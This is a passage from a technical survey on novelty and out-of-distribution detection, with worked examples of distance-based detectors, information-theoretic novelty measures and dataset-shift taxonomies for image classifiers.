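Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known data. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5% as long as the known data stay the same, but the share of unknowns the detector accepts depends on where they fall in the representation space. Sun and colleagues measured that share for their CIFAR-10 network, using unknown images from five other datasets.

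| Unknown pictures | Accepted as known, Mahalanobis | Accepted as known, nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

Sun and colleagues stress that the nearest-neighbor score did better on average, but the Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five collections. The choice between them depends on which unknowns one expects.

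Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if unknowns are rare. Suppose the delivery robot classifies 10,000 objects a day and 10 of them are unknown. A detector that matches the nearest-neighbor average would flag about 7 of the 10, along with about 500 known objects, so only about 1.4% of the objects it flagged would be unknown.

The calibration data also matters. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses Sun and colleagues' score but sets the threshold from the distances between the reference examples themselves. In the worked example, every training picture is at least 2 from its nearest neighbor, so the threshold would be at least 2 and the raccoon would be accepted. In a deep network the threshold can instead be too low, because training may pull the training pictures closer together than new pictures of the same classes. Calibrating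 on held-out pictures avoids both errors.

Bendale and Boult considered rejecting inputs beyond a fixed cut-off, but found it difficult to calibrate because the right value depends on the unknown unknowns. They also found that classes differ too much in their activation patterns to share one distance threshold. This is why OpenMax fits a separate Weibull curve to each class. If d is the distance from the class average, the probability that an input is an outlier is

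```
P(outlier) = 1 - e^(-((d - τ)/λ)^κ)    if d > τ, otherwise 0
```

where τ shifts the curve, λ stretches it and κ sets its shape. Suppose that the fit for dogs gives τ = 1, λ = 2 and κ = 2, and that d is the square root of M. The new dog has d = 2.12 and an outlier probability of 27%, while the raccoon has d = 4.24 and a probability of 93%. In a more varied class with λ = 4, a distance of 4.24 would give only 48%. Within one class the curve can't change the order of the inputs, since a larger distance never gives a smaller probability. Its benefit is that distances from different classes become comparable.

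### Features the encoder discards

In the worked example, the second feature alone separates dogs from birds perfectly. Training rewards a classifier only for telling the known classes apart, so the encoder could drop the first feature without losing any accuracy. Suppose a fox lies at (8, 0). With both features, M is 32 and the nearest training example is 6 away, so both scores reject the fox. Without the first feature, the fox lands on the average for dogs and M is 0, so any threshold that rejects the fox also rejects every dog.

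Scheirer calls this aliasing between known and unknown information, and concludes that the ability to detect novelty depends on how good the representation is. In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) point out that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that known classes form tight clusters. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so the scores (10, 0, 0) and (110, 100, 100) give identical probabilities although they are 173 units apart. They add a penalty for each example's distance from a fixed center for its class. This raised performance on TinyImageNet, the hardest of their six benchmarks, by 15.2% over earlier distance-based methods. Sun and colleagues got a similar benefit from contrastive training, which pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes other classes away. With this training, the average share of unknowns accepted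 as known under their nearest-neighbor score fell from 29.2% to 11.1%.

Some of the discarded information may survive in the earlier layers of the network. Lee and colleagues found that scores computed there often separated unknowns better than scores from the final layer. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as the unknowns, their plain final-layer score detected 54.5% of the unknowns while accepting 95% of the known pictures. Combining all layers and slightly altering each input to raise its score brought this to 96.4%. But house numbers look very different from animals and vehicles, so this result is little evidence that the method can tell foxes from dogs.

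Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance results without assumptions about which unknowns matter. Intuitively, any useful detector accepts some region of feature space, and there could always be an unknown class whose images all fall in that region. They also examine models that estimate the density of whole images, which sometimes assign higher density to unknown images than to training images, and attribute this to estimation errors. In Boult and colleagues' framework, the dissimilarity function is the necessary assumption, so a researcher who uses an encoder's distances also assumes that the distinctions its training preserved are the ones that matter.

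### Missing familiar features

A simpler detector, which uses no distances, rejects an input if its maximum logit (the highest class score before softmax) is low. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that this works mainly because unknown images lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them.

In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, pictures from those classes activated about 10 features above a level of 1, while pictures from the other four classes activated about 6.

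To find out which features respond to the object rather than the background, they blurred the object in each picture and recorded how each feature's activity changed. Many relevant features became less active, so they had been responding to something present in the object, while many others became more active because they had been responding to an absence. Each feature also has a positive or negative weight for each class, so a class's score can fall because expected features are missing or because the picture contains something that counts against the class.

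The unknown picture with the lowest maximum logit scored about 7.5 below the average for known pictures. Missing features with positive weights accounted for 6.2 of this gap, and absence features with negative weights for another 1.1. Features that respond to something present and have negative weights contributed only 0.13. Across all 857 unknown pictures, the features with positive weights accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

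This is good evidence about how the maximum logit works, but it comes from a weak detector. The network ranked an unknown picture as stranger than a known one only 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. And because the features came from training on known classes, the experiment was unlikely to find a feature that responds specifically to something new.

Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them, using the same ranking score.

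| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum logit beats the Mahalanobis score, which doesn't select features by class | CIFAR-10, six known and four unknown classes | 88.3% against 59.7% |
| | ImageNet, 1,000 known classes and 1,000 similar unknown ones | 73.2% against 51.5% |
| Hiding a known object makes it look novel | Blurring the objects in known pictures | Score falls from 67.1% to 54.0% |
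| Training on extra classes improves detection | CIFAR-100, 10 known classes with 80 extra ones | Score rises from 75.7% to 88.6% |

The poor Mahalanobis results seem to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that Mahalanobis scores clearly outperformed softmax scores. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of unknowns, along with the extra layers and input changes in Lee and colleagues' method. Lee and colleagues took their unknowns from other image collections, such as house numbers, which differ from CIFAR-10 pictures in texture and layout. Dietterich and Guyer held out classes from the same collection as the known classes, so their unknowns differed mainly in the object shown.

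If the hypothesis is right, a detector of this kind will miss a raccoon standing next to a dog, because the dog supplies all the familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. They also propose training a detector for "interesting image content" in general, and treating a region as novel if it is interesting but activates few learned features.

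*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) tries to measure new features directly. The method in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* starts from a network already trained on a large collection of data, so that its early layers respond to a wide range of patterns. It then computes how much of an early layer's output the final encoding accounts for:

```
novelty = 1 - cos(angle between the layer's features and the part accounted for)
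```

If the features are (3, 4) and the final encoding accounts for (3, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.6, so the novelty is 0.4. If it accounts for all of (3, 4), the novelty is 0. The developer has to choose which layer to use, because some novelties appear in texture and others in the kind of object. The method can still detect only patterns that the early layers respond to.

### Better classifiers are better detectors

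In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Across the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and the ranking score was 0.95. Among networks of many designs trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unknown categories were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

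They then improved the ordinary classifier with standard techniques such as longer training and more varied versions of the training pictures, and used the maximum logit as the score. On TinyImageNet the ranking score rose from 57.7% to 83.0%, ahead of the specialized open-set methods. When they gave the best of those methods the same training improvements, it scored almost exactly the same on average as the improved ordinary classifier. Many reported advances in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better training rather than new detection methods.

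Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. More accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. But calibration is defined for inputs from known classes, so a calibrated classifier can still be confident about a raccoon. Another explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that a more accurate classifier learns more specific features of dogs, and a raccoon has fewer of them.

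Under either explanation, an accurate classifier can still fail to detect novelty. The encoder that drops the first feature classifies dogs and birds perfectly but accepts the fox. The correlation shows that such failures are not typical, probably because realistic tasks with many classes require richer features than telling dogs from birds does. Similarity to known classes still makes detection harder, and on a bird collection the improved classifier scored 88.3% on the easier unknown species and 79.3% on the harder ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the confident confusion of new categories with similar known ones the "familiarity trap".

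Vaze and colleagues also compared similarity with openness, the older measure of difficulty, which depends only on the number of classes. Choosing unknown categories more similar to the known ones lowered the ImageNet score by 5 to 6 points, while raising the number of unknown categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

### Where the encoder belongs

The analyst can count the encoder as part of the perceptual operator or as part of the agent, as in the mapping of open-set recognition onto the framework, and the same mistake gets a different name depending on the choice. The table assumes that if the encoder is part of the agent, the observation dissimilarity compares the photographs roughly as a person would.

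| Event | Encoder in the perceptual operator | Encoder in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The fox lands on the average for dogs, and the program answers "dog" | No observation novelty, so the fox is imperceptible | Observation novelty that the agent ignores |
| A half-hidden dog lands far from every class, and the program answers "unknown" | Observation novelty and agent novelty, both faux | Agent novelty alone, also faux |

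This affects evaluation, because an evaluator who excuses agents for imperceptible novelties would excuse the mistake on the fox in the first column, which better training might have prevented. It makes more sense to count the encoder as part of the agent if the team being tested trained it. If every team receives the same fixed encoder, counting it as perception keeps the comparison fair.

The effect of updating the encoder also depends on whether the encoder is part of perception or part of the agent. Retraining changes the features of old photographs, so if the encoder is part of perception, a familiar dog can become an observation novelty. The developers would have to run every stored example through the new encoder before comparing distances again. If the encoder is part of the agent, only the state recognition function has changed.

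The question becomes harder with foundation models, which are networks trained on very large general collections and then reused for many tasks. In an early example, Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer rejected unknowns better than its accuracy predicted, but its earlier training had included categories that the test treated as unknown. Collections from the internet include many images of foxes, so holding out foxes from a later training stage doesn't show how a model first trained on such a collection handles something it was never trained on.

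Under the framework, whether the first fox is novel depends on whether the encoder's earlier training counts as part of the agent's experience. If the encoder is part of perception, its training data stay outside the record, and the fox is a world novelty for a program trained on dogs and birds. If the encoder is part of the agent, the record arguably includes the foxes in that data, and the fox isn't novel. A high detection score for a foundation model can therefore mean that the model detects novelty well or that the test contained little novelty. To tell which, evaluators need to know what was in the earlier training data or test with things that did not exist when the data were collected.

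### Prediction error in a learned world model

Distances between single inputs miss changes in how the world responds to actions. The CartPole measure covers these by comparing what two simulated worlds do next, but it requires the equations of both. An agent can approximate it by learning a world model, a network g that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The dissimilarity score is then the prediction error:

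```
e_t = ‖x_{t+1} - g(x_t, a_t)‖²
```

A learned model makes errors even in the world it was trained in, so developers have to set the threshold using held-out normal runs, as they do for photographs.

In the falling-object example, raising gravity from 9.8 to 12 changes the velocity after one 0.02-second step by 0.044 meters per second. If the learned model's errors in the normal world average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single error of 0.044 is unremarkable. But if the errors are independent, their average over 25 steps has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a shift of 0.044 stands out clearly after half a second. Averaging squared errors gives a weaker signal, about 2.7 standard deviations rather than 4.4, because squaring discards the errors' signs. Averaging over more steps reveals smaller changes but delays detection.

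A large prediction error can also come from something familiar but unpredictable. The delivery robot's model will predict the movement of blowing leaves poorly every autumn, however many it has observed. The robot therefore has to compare each error with the usual error in that situation, and its estimate of the usual error can be wrong. If the model keeps learning, the error caused by something new will shrink, so the robot has to record the novelty before the error becomes too small to detect.

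Prediction error is appealing mainly because it could serve as a score for both classifiers and agents that act. Scheirer lists predictive coding, in which a system continually predicts its own input, among the hints that a single theory could cover both. Prediction error can also reveal novelty that comparing pictures would miss. Black ice and wet pavement look the same to the robot, but when it brakes on the ice, the next picture shows it farther down the street than the model predicted.

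## Measuring novelty in bits of information

Measuring novelty by distance in feature space requires choosing an encoder, a distance and a threshold. Boult and colleagues allow an information-theoretic measure as the dissimilarity function but don't specify one. Members of their team have tried to derive novelty from information theory in two proposals, which would leave less to choose. One measures how much an agent's program changes when it learns the novelty. The other checks whether the observations still fit any explanation the agent is considering.

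A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning which of eight equally likely things happened gives three bits, because three such answers are enough to identify it. In general, an event with probability P gives -log₂ P bits, which is called its surprisal. A certain event gives zero bits, and an event that a model rules out gives infinitely many. The information in a string of symbols can also be measured without probabilities, by the length of the shortest program that prints the string, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about a million bits long.

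### Representation edit distance

Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes to measure how hard a novelty is by how much an agent's program must change to deal with it. He divides the agent's model of the world into a representation, such as a list of facts, an equation or the weights of a neural network, and a program that uses it to make predictions. The size of the prediction program hardly changes, so he counts only the representation.

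A good representation is short but explains most of the data. Alspector gives the example of fitting a curve to points. A curve through every point needs as many coefficients as there are points, while a simple curve needs only a few, plus a record of small deviations. If new points follow a sine wave instead, the deviations take many bits to record, a sign that the agent needs a different curve.

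The ideal measure comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who calls it generalization difficulty:

```
GD = K(post | pre) / K(post)
```

Here "pre" is the shortest program that performs optimally in training, and "post" is the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill after the novelty. K(post) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the second program, and K(post | pre) is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the first. The ratio K(post | pre) / K(post) is about 0 if the old program already reaches the required skill and about 1 if it doesn't help produce the new one.

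No program can compute K for every string, so Alspector replaces it with C, the length of a compressed version of the representation. He leaves the exact way of counting edits open but suggests the difference in length:

```
RED = (C(post) - C(pre)) / C(post)
```

Suppose a crafting agent stores 19 facts at 20 bits each and has to add one fact about fences. Its representation edit distance (RED) is (400 - 380)/400, or 0.05. If it had to add 19 facts instead, the RED would be 0.5.

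The difference in length misses changes that replace one thing with another. If a CartPole agent changes its value for gravity from 9.8 to 12, its representation stays the same length and the RED is 0. Retraining a neural network changes its weights but usually not their number, so at a fixed number of bits per weight the difference is again 0. A better approximation of K(post | pre) is the compressed length of the two representations together minus the compressed length of the old one. This is the number of extra bits the new one needs once the old one is known. Alspector describes a similar measure, the normalized compression distance, but does not build it into RED.

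### Why the programs must be nearly optimal

Suppose one CartPole agent stores the equations of motion, and another stores a table of the next reading for each of 10,000 situations. When gravity changes, the first agent edits one number and the second edits nearly the whole table. The novelty is the same, and true Kolmogorov complexity would give about the same result for both agents, because the shortest program that prints the table uses the equations. An ordinary compressor such as gzip would not reduce the table to the equations.

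A lossless compressor gives only an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, and the gap can grow without bound, though Alspector writes that any such compressor gives the complexity plus a constant. For example, a short program can print a billion digits of pi, while gzip finds no pattern in them. He therefore requires representations close to the smallest that can match an oracle to a given accuracy. Scheirer lists the need for good approximations to these smallest representations as the method's main constraint.

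The formula also requires the program that exists after the agent has adapted. A delivery robot that meets its first snowdrift has no such program yet, so it can't use RED to decide whether to stop. For detection, Alspector relies on a mismatch between what the agent expected and what it observes. The agent then checks whether it has met the thing before, since a live fish in a desert would surprise an agent that knows fish but wouldn't be a novelty to it.

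An evaluator can calculate RED before the agent can. In a simulator that generates all the test novelties, a developer could write a near-optimal program for them and measure how much editing each agent would need to match it. This could help evaluators rank novelties by difficulty, although an agent may find a solution very different from the developer's.

Alspector also wants to account for what the agent knew beforehand. For example, a drug company that already has vaccine technology might need only one look at the shape of a new virus variant. He therefore divides RED by the agent's prior knowledge plus its relevant experience. But his practical formula for prior knowledge, (C(post) - C(pre))/C(post), is backwards. It gives 0 for an agent that already has the whole solution and 1 for an agent that has none of it. Using C(pre)/C(post) instead would fix this if the old representation is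 part of the new one.

Anyone can compute RED with ordinary software, for facts, equations and networks alike. But the designer still chooses the form of the representation, the compressor and the required level of skill. Alspector's examples are only illustrations, and he leaves experimental tests to future work.

### One space and a set of hypotheses

The 2025 reformulation by Prijatelj and colleagues builds everything from one general kind of space. Its simplest system has two such spaces, one for the process that generates the data and one for a predictor that observes that process perfectly. The paper's results concern this system and assume that the predictor doesn't influence what it observes, so they cover a program that watches a pole fall but not one that pushes the cart.

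Even with a single space, the designer must still choose a dissimilarity measure. Prijatelj and colleagues claim that a single space is sufficient for measuring novelty "as long as the space and measure capture the novelty of interest", and they allow measures that ignore differences irrelevant to the task.

The larger change is that what counts as known is now the predictor's hypothesis set, in which each hypothesis is a program that could have generated the observations. Identifying information consists of the bits that verify or falsify a hypothesis. The set is misspecified if no hypothesis in it adequately describes the real process. Novelty here means that the predictor discovers this misspecification because the observations have falsified every hypothesis.

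Suppose the hypotheses are "always 0" and "alternate 0, 1", each with an initial probability of one half, and the predictor observes 0, 0, 1.

| Step | Observation | "Always 0" predicts | "Alternate 0, 1" predicts | Hypotheses left | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | "Always 0" | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Already eliminated | None | Infinite |

The first observation provides no identifying information because both hypotheses predicted it. The second eliminates "alternate 0, 1". The third eliminates "always 0", which signals novelty because no hypothesis remains. The sample complexity, the number of observations the predictor needs to verify a hypothesis or falsify all of them, is 3.

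The sequence 0, 1, 1 also signals novelty at step 3, even though both symbols have already appeared. This lets the theory cover changes in how one observation follows from another. In the falling-object example, velocity rises by 0.196 per step if gravity is 9.8 and by 0.240 if it is 12. If these are the only hypotheses, a single rise of 0.300 falsifies both, even if the object has often fallen at that speed before.

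The published algorithm for this procedure needs a correction. It goes through a sorted list of hypotheses, but it checks whether the current hypothesis is larger than the observed sequence only right after skipping a smaller one. Given 0, 1, 0, 0, it skips "always 0" at step 2 and matches "alternate 0, 1" through step 3. It then misses the mismatch at step 4 and reports the sequence as known. Moving the check outside the skipping loop fixes this.

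### What a predictor can establish in finite time

A single mismatch falsifies a hypothesis, but verifying it requires every symbol to match. Prijatelj and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can verify an infinitely long sequence. For example, a thousand zeros rule out "alternate 0, 1" but don't establish "always 0", because the next symbol could be a 1.

Novelty is easier to establish when the hypothesis set is finite and the hypotheses make definite predictions. If the observed sequence matches none of them, each one eventually makes a wrong prediction, and novelty is established once the last one has failed.

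Prijatelj and colleagues state that an infinite set of hypotheses also works if it is sorted, but this is not always true. Suppose the hypotheses are that a lamp will burn for n days and then stay dark, with one hypothesis for every whole number n. These can be sorted by n. A lamp that never fails matches none of them, but after any number of days infinitely many hypotheses remain possible, so the predictor never detects the novelty.

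A set is computable if a program can always decide, in finite time, whether something belongs to it. Prijatelj and colleagues prove that a set is computable exactly when its sample complexity is finite for every possible sequence, whatever order the program compares the symbols in. If a set is only computably enumerable, a program can confirm every member but may run forever on a non-member. The standard example is the set of programs that eventually stop. One can run a program and see it stop, but if it keeps running, one may never find out whether it will. A predictor whose known set was only computably enumerable could confirm that something is familiar but might never establish that something is novel.

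A predictor with a finite set of definite hypotheses can detect novelty from its own observations. This is an advantage over world novelty in Boult and colleagues' framework, which only an oracle can establish.

### When the hypotheses are random

Most useful hypotheses give only probabilities. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time can produce any finite sequence of heads and tails, so no such sequence strictly falsifies the hypothesis that the coin has this bias. The predictor therefore has to accept some uncertainty and stops when one hypothesis reaches a chosen probability p.

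How long this takes depends on how similar the hypotheses are, as measured by relative entropy. Prijatelj and colleagues describe relative entropy as the average number of extra bits needed to send the outcomes of one process in a code optimized for another. Suppose a coin is fair, and the predictor starts with equal belief in the true hypothesis and one alternative. If p is 0.95, the evidence must favor the true hypothesis by 19 to 1, or about 4.25 bits.

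| Alternative hypothesis | Average evidence per toss | Approximate number of tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% heads | 0.74 bits | 6 |
| 60% heads | 0.03 bits | 144 |

Standard learning theory instead gives an upper limit on the sample complexity that depends on the number of hypotheses. With 8 hypotheses, a probability of 0.95 and an accepted error of 0.1, the limit is 51 observations, whatever the hypotheses are. Prijatelj and colleagues want the full distribution of the sample complexity, which also depends on the starting probabilities and on what each hypothesis predicts.

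The main theorem of Prijatelj and colleagues assumes a fixed, finite set of hypotheses with finite descriptions, one of which is true and distinguishable from the rest. It also assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed, and that every hypothesis starts with a probability below p. The number of observations then has a finite mean and finite higher moments, which together determine its whole distribution. A computer can therefore approximate this distribution to any precision its resources allow. The paper also extends the result to processes with limited memory whose statistics stay constant over time and can be estimated from a single long run.

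The proof has a gap, because finite moments don't always determine a distribution. For independent observations, the conclusion should still hold, since the chance that the predictor remains undecided shrinks exponentially. The printed formula for the average is also less useful than it looks, because one of its terms is a total over all the observations, so the number of observations appears on both sides.

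### The threshold returns

These results assume that the true hypothesis is in the set. If it isn't, the predictor will still settle on the hypothesis that fits best, so it needs a separate test for novelty. Prijatelj and colleagues compare the observed frequencies with each hypothesis and reject a hypothesis if the relative entropy exceeds -log₂ q, where the designer chooses q. If every hypothesis fails, the observations are probably novel.

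Suppose the predictor's only hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the coin is fair. In the long run, the difference is about 0.029 bits. With q at 0.99, the limit is about 0.014 bits, so the fair coin counts as novel. With q at 0.9, the limit is 0.152 bits, and the coin counts as known no matter how many tosses the predictor observes. q is thus a novelty threshold, much like δ_o in the original framework. The paper's theorem that falsification takes a finite number of observations must therefore also assume that the real process differs from every hypothesis by more than the limit.

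The test also needs a warm-up period. After one toss the observed frequency of heads is either 0% or 100%, which differs from a fair coin by a full bit, so the test always rejects a correct fair-coin hypothesis. With q at 0.9, the chance of this false alarm is about 11% after 10 tosses and less than 1 in 100,000 after 100.

Prijatelj and colleagues treat this test as equivalent to checking whether the average surprisal of the observations is close to its expected value under the hypothesis, but the two tests can disagree. Under a fair-coin hypothesis, heads and tails each have exactly one bit of surprisal, so a thousand heads in a row pass the second test but clearly fail the first.

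The second test does help with characterization. Suppose the hypothesis is 60% heads. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the observations are more probable under the hypothesis than typical observations would be, which suggests that the hypothesis is biased in the right direction but too weakly. If the coin lands heads 10% of the time, the observations are less probable than typical ones, so the hypothesis is biased in the wrong direction.

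Prijatelj and colleagues' theory covers how to identify novelty, but they leave to future work how a predictor learns a new hypothesis. Alspector's measure, by contrast, can be calculated only after someone has found the new hypothesis.

The designer must also choose the hypothesis set, and this choice largely determines what is novel. If a CartPole predictor considers only a gravity of 9.8, a gravity of 12 is novel. If it considers every value from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.1, the same gravity is one of its hypotheses, and the predictor only has to identify it. If the set contained every possible sequence, nothing would be novel.

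For falling objects, we can use physics to choose which hypotheses to include. For photographs, each hypothesis would have to be a program that generates pictures of dogs or birds with realistic probabilities. The models that Zhang and colleagues examined don't estimate such probabilities reliably, so a model of dog pictures could assign a high probability to a picture of a raccoon.

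## Novelty compared with dataset shift

Prijatelj and colleagues' novelty test compares the frequencies a predictor observes with those it expects. An older theory of changed frequencies, from statistics and machine learning, compares a program's training data with the data it receives in use. Researchers call any difference between the two distributions dataset shift, a term that Quiñonero-Candela and co-editors introduced in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009).

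### Which factor changes

Suppose a garden camera supplies a program that sorts birds into sparrows and finches, and the program registers only whether a bird looks streaked or plain. Call the look x and the species y. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of look and species, and there are two ways to split it into factors:

```
P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)
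```

P(x) is how often each look occurs, and P(y) is how often each species occurs. P(y|x) is the probability of a species given the look, and P(x|y) is the probability of a look given the species. In the invented training data, half the birds are sparrows, and 80% of sparrows and 20% of finches are streaked. The best rule is to answer "sparrow" for streaked birds and "finch" for plain ones, which is right 80% of the time.

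Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers used different names for the same shift and the same name for different shifts. They propose sorting shifts by which factor changes and by the direction of causation between features and class. In credit card fraud, the features (the user's behavior) determine the class, while in medical diagnosis the class (the disease) determines the features (the symptoms).

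| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Where it can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | Features determine class |
| Prior probability shift, or label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Class determines features |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | Features determine class |
| Concept shift | P(x given y) | P(y) | Class determines features |

Both factors can also change at once, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to deal with at the time.

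Bird photographs fit either causal direction. A bird's species determines its plumage, but if y is the name a person gives the bird after looking at the picture, the picture determines y. If the camera switches to infrared and the mix of species stays the same, most later authors call the change covariate shift, but under the 2012 definitions it is concept shift if species causes plumage, because P(x|y) has changed.

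The factor that stays the same tells the developers what they can reuse. Suppose the garden goes from 50% sparrows to 90%, and each species looks the way it did before. This is prior probability shift, and *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct a classifier's probabilities for it with Bayes' theorem. For a plain bird, the probability of "sparrow" changes as follows:

```
before:  0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20
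after:   0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69
```

The best program now always answers "sparrow" and is right 90% of the time. The old rule is still right 80% of the time, so anyone who monitors only its accuracy won't notice the change, although its average regret has risen from 0 to 10 percentage points.

The correction requires knowing which kind of shift has occurred, and unlabelled pictures don't reveal that. In the new garden, 74% of birds look streaked. Two explanations fit this figure equally well:

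| Explanation | Share of sparrows | Chance that a plain bird is a sparrow | Best answer for a plain bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability shift | 90% | 69% | Sparrow |
| Covariate shift | 64% | 20% | Finch |

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) reports that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish these two shifts, so we have to assume which factor stayed fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the two can even coincide. For example, if all sparrows were streaked and all finches plain, the move to 90% sparrows would leave both P(y|x) and P(x|y) unchanged.

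### Semantic shift

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that don't come from the training distribution. Researchers who work on it mostly care about new classes, such as the first thrush in the garden. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the appearance of new classes semantic shift and write it as a change in P(y). *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses the same formula. As written, the formula also covers the rise from 50% to 90% sparrows, which adds no new class.

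*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) treats concept shift and semantic shift as the same thing, a change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) changes. The rise in sparrows counts under this definition too, because it raises the probability that a plain bird is a sparrow from 20% to 69%. The definition also conflicts with the 2012 one, under which concept shift leaves P(x) unchanged if the features determine the class. Readers who see "semantic shift" or "concept shift" in a paper therefore have to check the formula and whether the author means it literally.

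Yang and colleagues use the distinction between covariate and semantic shift to organize five research areas that had developed separately.

| Task | Shift to detect | Must the program also name known classes? | In the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate | No | Flag an infrared picture of a sparrow |
| Novelty detection, or semantic anomaly detection | Semantic | No | Flag a thrush |
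| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Yes | Flag a thrush and tell sparrows from finches |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Usually semantic | Yes | The same |
| Outlier detection | Either | No | Find the odd pictures in a finished collection |

"Novelty detection" here means only the detection of unseen classes, which is much narrower than novelty in Boult and colleagues' framework. Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differ mainly in how researchers test them. Open-set tests usually use held-out classes from one dataset as the unknowns, while out-of-distribution tests take the unknowns from other datasets. Open-set researchers also tend to avoid extra training data, because they want guarantees about open space risk. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain. A 2026 survey,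 *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, treats open-set learning as a form of class distribution shift, since people always find new topics to write about.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, think the two tasks have now merged. They found no open-set papers at top conferences that used models connecting pictures with text, such as CLIP. The definition of an unknown has also changed. With CLIP, the user types in a list of classes, and anything outside it counts as out-of-distribution. A thrush is then unknown if the list is "sparrow, finch", even if CLIP's training data contained thousands of thrushes. This is a useful test of whether a program can stick to a list, but it no longer measures novelty in Boult and colleagues' sense, because past experience has no role in it.

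Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. Many want the classifier to recognize a sparrow in infrared, so they consider flagging the picture an error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) therefore argues for separating the detection of covariate shift from that of semantic shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) counters that some covariate shifts make the task ill-posed even though the classes are the same. If infrared hides the sparrow's streaks, for instance, the classifier can't identify the bird and should report that. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, define what to detect relative to the deployed model, whatever the cause of the shift. The infrared sparrow can then be a target for one classifier and not for another, which makes their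 approach the closest to the framework's agent-relative view.

### From shifts to novelties

We can map dataset shifts onto the framework by reusing the earlier theory for classifiers, in which each world state is one labelled photograph and D_w compares only the labels. The program now uses full pictures instead of one feature.

| Change in the garden | Type of shift | World novelty? | Observation novelty? |
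|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows rise from 50% to 90% | Prior probability | No | No |
| The same, but the world state includes the mix of species | Prior probability | Yes, if the change in the mix exceeds δ_w | Only if the change in the mix of looks exceeds δ_o |
| The camera switches to infrared | Covariate | No | Yes, if the pictures differ enough (faux novelty) |
| Ornithologists split sparrows into two species | Concept | Yes | No (imperceptible novelty) |
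| Ornithologists reclassify some finches as sparrows | Concept | No, unless D_w also compares traits | No |
| The first thrush arrives | Semantic | Yes | Yes, if it looks different enough |

The second row follows a remark by Boult and colleagues that changed probabilities can be a world novelty if the world state includes them. The rest of the mapping is a reconstruction from the definitions, and the cited authors do not propose it.

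In the first row, every sparrow matches a sparrow in the record, so none is novel, however common sparrows have become. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the related example of a chief executive whose salary is an outlier among the employees' salaries but isn't novel, because everybody knows about it.

If the world state includes the mix, the share of sparrows has changed by 0.4 and the share of streaked birds by 0.24. With both thresholds at 0.3, the change is an imperceptible world novelty. If the mix changed in small steps, each step could stay below both thresholds, as gradual drift does elsewhere. A single picture has no mix, so the observation has to be a batch of pictures.

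The two relabelling rows take the label to be the name people give a picture. When ornithologists split the sparrows, the birds and pictures stay the same, and only P(y|x) changes. The new name is a new label, so it is a world novelty, but no camera can detect it. Reclassified finches are harder to count as novel, because their new label, "sparrow", is already in the record. D_w would have to compare each bird's traits along with its label, so that a bird with a finch's traits and the label "sparrow" matches nothing in the record.

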